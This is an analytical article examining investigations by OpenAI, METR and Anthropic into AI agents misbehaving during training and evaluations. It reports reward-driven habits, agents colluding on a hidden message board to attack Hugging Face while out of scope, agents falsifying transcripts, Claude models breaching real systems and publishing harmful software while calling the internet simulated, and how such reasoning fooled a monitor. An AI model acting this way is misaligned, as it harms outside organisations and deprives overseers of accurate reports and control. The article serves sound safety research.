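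OpenAI next examined the rewards, using its coding agent, Codex, to compare responses from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same task that did not. The reward for the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the responses with these words in 76.2% of the datasets audited. Comparing responses to the same task removes differences in topic, but the evidence is still correlational. The reward may have favoured playful responses in general, which happened to mention goblins more often. OpenAI could test whether the word itself raised the score by replacing "goblin" with a plainer word in each response and scoring it again.

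The distinction matters less for explaining what training reinforced. Reinforcement learning makes a whole rewarded response more likely, including any odd words in it, so the habit could grow even if mentioning goblins did not itself affect the reward. However, the 76.2% is a share of datasets, so it does not measure how much higher the scores were or how much of the habit this reward accounts for.

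The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy prompt, yet the model also mentioned goblins without it. OpenAI tracked both conditions over training and found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in each. For example, if mentions with the prompt tripled from 10 to 30 per thousand responses, those without it might have tripled from 1 to 3. OpenAI inferred that the habit had transferred from responses with the prompt to those without it. That is plausible, but a second reward that favoured whimsical language everywhere would also make mentions rise together in both conditions.

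OpenAI also proposed an explanation based on a feedback loop, in which developers reuse a model's responses as examples for supervised fine-tuning, the stage where a model learns to imitate written answers. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, but the search can't show how much these affected the model's behaviour.

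In March, OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, and GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned goblins less often. This deliberately changed what triggered the habit, but not the training that had produced it. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 had, as one would expect if the habit had spread beyond the prompt.

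To show that the reward caused the habit, OpenAI would need to compare two training runs that differed only in that reward, much like Nautiyal's test with a planted word. It reports no such comparison. Its account is still the best available because each step relies on a process known to occur in training, and no obvious alternative explains both the concentration in Nerdy and the higher scores. The search was also unusually easy because the word was distinctive, so OpenAI could find examples by searching text and reward records, without gradient-based attribution.

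### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can exploit a specified software flaw. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access, but roughly 1,200 communicated on an improvised message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

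OpenAI let three outside investigators work on its premises for six days. Two were from METR, which evaluates AI models independently, and one was from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is their account of the visit. They worked from more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts with chains of thought. Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long.

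On their first visit, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much was missing, they later tried to trace a random sample of messages to the agents that wrote them. They could trace only three of 15 messages about the attack. A larger check by OpenAI put the coverage at roughly 30%. For the final visit, OpenAI instead selected transcripts by whether the agent had used the board, and the investigators could trace 99 of 100 random messages.

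The change in selection mattered as much as the change in size, because transcripts chosen for signs of intrusion can't show how common intrusion was among the agents.

### Why the agents attacked

The instructions allowed agents to use only the specified flaw. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks cannot be solved this way, which they had not intended. Within hours, the agents had found another way to work out the answers. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that a grader would read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained in the wrong way. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this grader worked, and less to steal answers.

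OpenAI had not implemented the check, so the agents could have earned full marks with the answers they already had. Bellot and colleagues' point about unknown beliefs applies here, because an observer who knew the real scoring rule and assumed that the agents knew it too would have seen no reason for the attack.

The direct evidence of motive comes from chains of thought. AI analysts read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and tagged every reason they found. The table lists five of the seven tags.

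| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or transcripts from a private dataset | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Most agents had several tags, so the first two rows do little to distinguish the two main motives. When the analysts picked one main reason for each agent, they chose understanding the grader for about 60% and getting solutions or other agents' transcripts for about 30%. METR had no time to check these classifications carefully, and it thinks the two reasons were often hard to tell apart, since an agent might want transcripts for something other than the solutions in them.

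OpenAI's own technical report on the incident describes the agents as trying to cheat by finding solutions online. The order of events favours METR's reading, because agents that could already work out the answers had little use for stolen ones. But some agents had no clear idea how the attack would help them. One of the attack's main coordinators reasoned only that other agents' logs might contain something new.

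A better test would be to tell agents truthfully how the grader worked and see whether they still joined. The investigators couldn't run this test on the research model because OpenAI had deactivated it and blocked access even for its own researchers.

The chains of thought give clearer evidence that agents knew they were exceeding their task. One agent noted that the attack was out of scope but continued, giving its reasons as "task impossible, peers doing it". More than 90% of the agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours quickly joined in. Many wrote that they wanted to help the group, and some took part in experiments that could have made them fail their own task. One OpenAI researcher suggested that this behaviour came from training agents to collaborate, but testing that explanation was outside METR's remit.

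### AI agents as analysts

The investigators could not have read 1,300 such transcripts in six days, so they delegated most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. This used about $400,000 of model credits, which OpenAI supplied free. The investigators ran 12 sweeps over the full set, each for one kind of behaviour. The model picked out relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another agent then read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of others, and wrote a report. The investigators tried to check the work by hand, but the reports came to well over a thousand pages.

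METR says these analysts are often unreliable. One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a figure, and another made up differences between two sets of transcripts. Agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts, and an early search for deception missed these falsifications.

False alarms are easier to correct than missed cases, because investigators can read the cases a sweep returns. One sweep for agents that had considered alerting a human returned ten cases. Investigators read them and found that between three and six were genuine, and none of those led to an alert. They don't know where to look for missed cases, but they could estimate how many a sweep misses by planting known examples in the transcripts beforehand.

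The analysts also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an analyst failed to make clear that an agent's conduct was malicious and deceptive. A second analyst, asked to review the case, suggested that the first had overstated the problem because other agents had approved the action. Errors like these tend to favour the agent, so adding more analysts of the same kind won't cancel them out. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. METR did not notice it deliberately misleading them but could not rule this out.

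METR believes a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of these mistakes, but that nobody could have done the work by hand in the time available. The reconstruction of events is the most reliable part of its account, because messages and actions from different agents can corroborate each other. The counts of motives depend much more on the analysts' judgment.

### What OpenAI found in its training records

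The scope of METR's investigation excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether it was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI addressed training in its own report, published the same day in August.

It first looked at which tasks agents discussed on the message board. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model, but these made up 93% of the tasks discussed. If these figures count each task once, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Getting stuck therefore seems to have led agents to look for other approaches. But an agent with an unsolved task also keeps working for longer, which gives it more time to find the board.

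Agents were also more likely to use the board when OpenAI allowed them more reasoning. OpenAI set these allowances, so this comparison is closer to an experiment, but it still can't separate greater persistence from greater opportunity. In a test that OpenAI built afterwards, using ChatGPT's usual software and system prompt could reduce the tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

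OpenAI reviewed chains of thought and actions from millions of earlier rollouts to study the effect of training. In one run that contributed to the research model, agents explored or exploited parts of their environment that the task did not call for (out-of-bounds probing) at a higher rate as training progressed. Some of this probing had earned reward. For example, one agent that had to recreate a program without seeing it found a way to access the original, copied it and received a positive reward.

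The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. OpenAI believes agents first generalised this behaviour from tasks in which they work together through an official tool.

Reinforcement would produce both the rewarded examples and the rising rate. The rising rate is better evidence, since a search of millions of rollouts for conduct like that in the incident was likely to find some examples. But OpenAI relied on chains of thought to find such conduct, so the measured rate could also rise if the model only became more explicit about it. OpenAI also did not compare the model with one trained without the faulty tasks.

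Anthropic partly filled this gap by testing Claude models in a simplified simulation of the incident. None of eight ordinary models attacked the simulated Hugging Face. Anthropic also deliberately trained a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 on tasks that encourage reward hacking, and this variant attacked in 38% of runs. Because the test changed the training itself, it is evidence that rewarded cheating can lead to such an attack, though in a different company's model and with much simpler exploits.

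### Anthropic's two explanations

Nine days after OpenAI disclosed the incident, Anthropic published a review of its own tests, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It reports that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The models had been doing security exercises in which they had to retrieve a secret piece of text from a fictional target. They had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

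This review covered about 141,000 transcripts in which Anthropic thought Claude could have reached the internet. An AI-assisted search had missed another set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. Anthropic found that set in August while gathering transcripts for METR, and it contained a fourth incident, from January.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, selected 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Finding all four known incidents is only modest evidence that the search was thorough, because a method that caught 80% of such incidents would still find all four about 41% of the time (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41).

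In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures. The models regularly wrote that the internet was part of a simulation, and Anthropic thought they attacked real targets because they believed this. In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation, saying it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's own statements. It instead attributed the incidents to biased reasoning, which means reading the evidence selectively to justify carrying on, and recklessness, which means being willing to pursue the task even when this could cause harm.

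The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which published harmful software on a public site, where 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the run on its own, and the copies judged that 79% of the pieces came from real systems. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly recognised about 1% as signs of the real internet, described 72% as part of a simulation and not addressed the question for the other 27%. The comparison is not quite fair, because Anthropic asked the copies directly and nobody had asked the original, but that difference can't explain why the original so often gave the opposite answer.

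### Editing the transcript

Anthropic also used resampling, in which researchers return to a point in a transcript, change something, and let the model continue many times. Resampling serves the same purpose as moving the coin in CoinRun.

Shortly before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, Anthropic added evidence that the internet was real. The share of continuations in which the model wrote that the internet might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead hardly changed. If the model had gone ahead because it believed the internet was simulated, weakening that belief should have changed how often it did so. Telling the model outright that the site was on the public internet and not a replica did stop it from using its original route, but in 22% of continuations it looked for a simulated alternative.

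The other two models that Anthropic studied closely responded to different edits. The table shows how often each model pressed on against its target.

| Model | Edit | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Evidence that the internet is real | about 45% | about 45% |
| Internal research model | Fictitious company in place of the real one | 94.5% | 100% |
| Internal research model | A statement in its own reasoning that the situation is real | 94.5% | 0% |
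| Opus 4.7 | A record showing a long-established business | 69% | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice that access is not permitted | 69% | 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | An operator's note forbidding access | 69% | 0% |

Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company had agreed to take part because it shared the fictional company's name and was reachable from the exercise. Evidence about permission therefore affected the model far more than evidence that the company was real. Outward behaviour was similar in all three incidents, but no single explanation fits them all.

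The internal research model's row also shows that a single transcript can be misleading. In the original run, the model recognised a real company and stopped, which looks like restraint, but when Anthropic replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten steps only 5.5% of the time.

Two further edits suggest why the models kept going. A reminder to stay within the named systems stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of continuations when it came immediately before the continuation, but in only 40% when three of the model's own steps came after it. Anthropic suspects that a model becomes more likely to continue a course of action once it is following it. The second edit gave the internal research model permission to end the task if its environment had failed, and the model then gave up every time within four steps of discovering that its target had shut down. This fits OpenAI's finding about unsolved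 tasks, and it is stronger evidence because Anthropic directly changed the condition. In the fourth incident, an early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to abort its task and found that the command did not work.

Resampling also has weaknesses. The edited transcript still contains the model's earlier conduct, which may encourage more of the same, and another model has to invent the outside systems' responses. Anthropic also relied on AI graders to classify the results. It trusts comparisons between conditions more than absolute rates, since a grader that is too strict or too lenient will affect both conditions.

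Anthropic found no single cause in training for Mythos 5's biased reasoning. Mild forms appeared in 3.4% of training episodes early on and 2.0% late, so training did not obviously reward them. In the most informative test, Anthropic resumed training from a copy of the model saved partway through, using more tasks that teach limits, such as impossible tasks that reward the model for giving up. The resulting model had an average bias score of about 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with about 4.1 for the released Mythos 5, which was trained from the same copy.

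This is closer to a controlled retraining test than anything OpenAI reported for the goblins or the Hugging Face incident. It shows what would have reduced the bias, which may differ from what produced it. The two versions may also differ in more than the extra tasks, because the released one had a new penalty for asking unnecessary questions.

### Chain of thought as evidence of motive

METR's account of motive and Anthropic's July explanation both relied heavily on what models wrote as they worked. Researchers usually test whether such reasoning is faithful by adding a hint to a question, such as a remark that a professor favours a certain answer. If the hint changes the model's answer, a faithful chain of thought should mention it.

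The rate at which models acknowledge using a hint varies widely between studies. Several recent papers cite a 2025 result by Chen and colleagues, in which models trained to reason at length seldom acknowledged using one. One of these papers, *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), gives the range as 1% to 20% of cases and contrasts it with a 2026 study by Young, which found rates between 39.7% and 89.9% across 12 open-weight models. Young also found that training method predicted faithfulness better than model size did.

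Part of the difference may come from how researchers measure it. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mentioned planted cues more often than older models did. But the absolute rates for all the models depended on the instructions given to the AI judge that decided whether a chain of thought mentioned the cue. A rate from one study therefore can't be used as an error rate for another model's transcripts.

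A chain of thought that omits a hint may be incomplete rather than false. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) found that the more times a model answered the same question, the more likely at least one attempt was to mention a professor's hint, though mentions of some other kinds of hint barely increased. The paper takes this as a sign that the hint shaped the reasoning even when the model did not mention it. The result is tentative because the AI judge used to detect mentions had a precision of only 36% and a recall of 31%. Whether a chain of thought is incomplete or false, an investigator with only one transcript may miss a cause of the model's behaviour.

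Hints are also artificial. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) instead tests explanations by changing prompts and seeing whether the answer changes. It found cases where the chain of thought left out important parts of a decision, so a reader could not have predicted the model's action from it. Interpretability tools did not help in its tests on Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model.

An agent's written reasoning may be more useful on long tasks. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) inserts errors into a chain of thought to see whether they affect what follows, and reports that the reasoning's causal role depends on how hard the task is. An agent that works for hours probably needs its notes to keep track of a plan. If so, the notes are good evidence of what it was planning, but not necessarily of why it preferred that plan. Mythos 5, for example, wrote openly about what it intended to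 do, but its reasons for thinking this harmless changed with the circumstances.

Its answers to questions were no more dependable. Anthropic paused the transcript at various points and asked whether the model's actions might affect real systems. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers, or 27% when told that the operators would not read the reply. Opus 4.7 said in 75% of answers that it had authorisation, but when Anthropic asked who had granted it, the model conceded every time that it had none. That concession was correct, but the pointed question may have prompted it.

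Anthropic used the models' internal activity as a partial check. It applied its tool for translating activations into text to 234 steps at which Mythos 5 called its environment simulated. At 44 of these steps, the translation indicated that the environment was real, though nothing in the surrounding text did. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because the tool can invent details.

Biased reasoning can also mislead an automated monitor. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the chain of thought, which led it to treat everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. The reasoning had the opposite effect in the internal research model's incident, which the monitor caught only because the model had written about the harm it had caused. Running a monitor with and without the reasoning would have caught both cases.

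An agent's admissions deserve more weight than its excuses. An agent in the Hugging Face incident wrote that the attack was out of scope, which counted against its next step, and it had no evident reason to make that up. Mythos 5's claims about a simulation, by contrast, removed an obstacle to continuing. A lack of written reasoning is weaker evidence than either. METR found very little written reasoning about hiding from people, but the agents may have had reasons they did not write down or that the AI analysts overlooked.

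### What investigators could see and publish

METR's investigators could ask OpenAI for data and spoke with nine of its researchers, but they could not search its systems. OpenAI could redact anything that was not public. It limited the report to thirty verbatim extracts from chains of thought and removed some details of how it had trained and used the research model. METR states that the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where it says otherwise. METR took no payment apart from the free credits. It acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in affected some of its decisions when drafting the report and negotiating redactions.

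Anthropic's terms for outside reviewers have varied. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions. In METR's later study of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers can see METR's conclusions but cannot check much of the reasoning behind them.

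Anthropic has agreed to give METR transcripts from outside the period of the four security incidents and to let staff share confidential information. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, and both sides can extend it. The additional transcripts could help show whether the conduct is part of a wider pattern, which METR's remit at OpenAI did not cover. Anthropic has also published the Mythos 5 transcript, so anyone can check Anthropic's interpretation of that run. Repeating the resampling experiments would also require access to the model.
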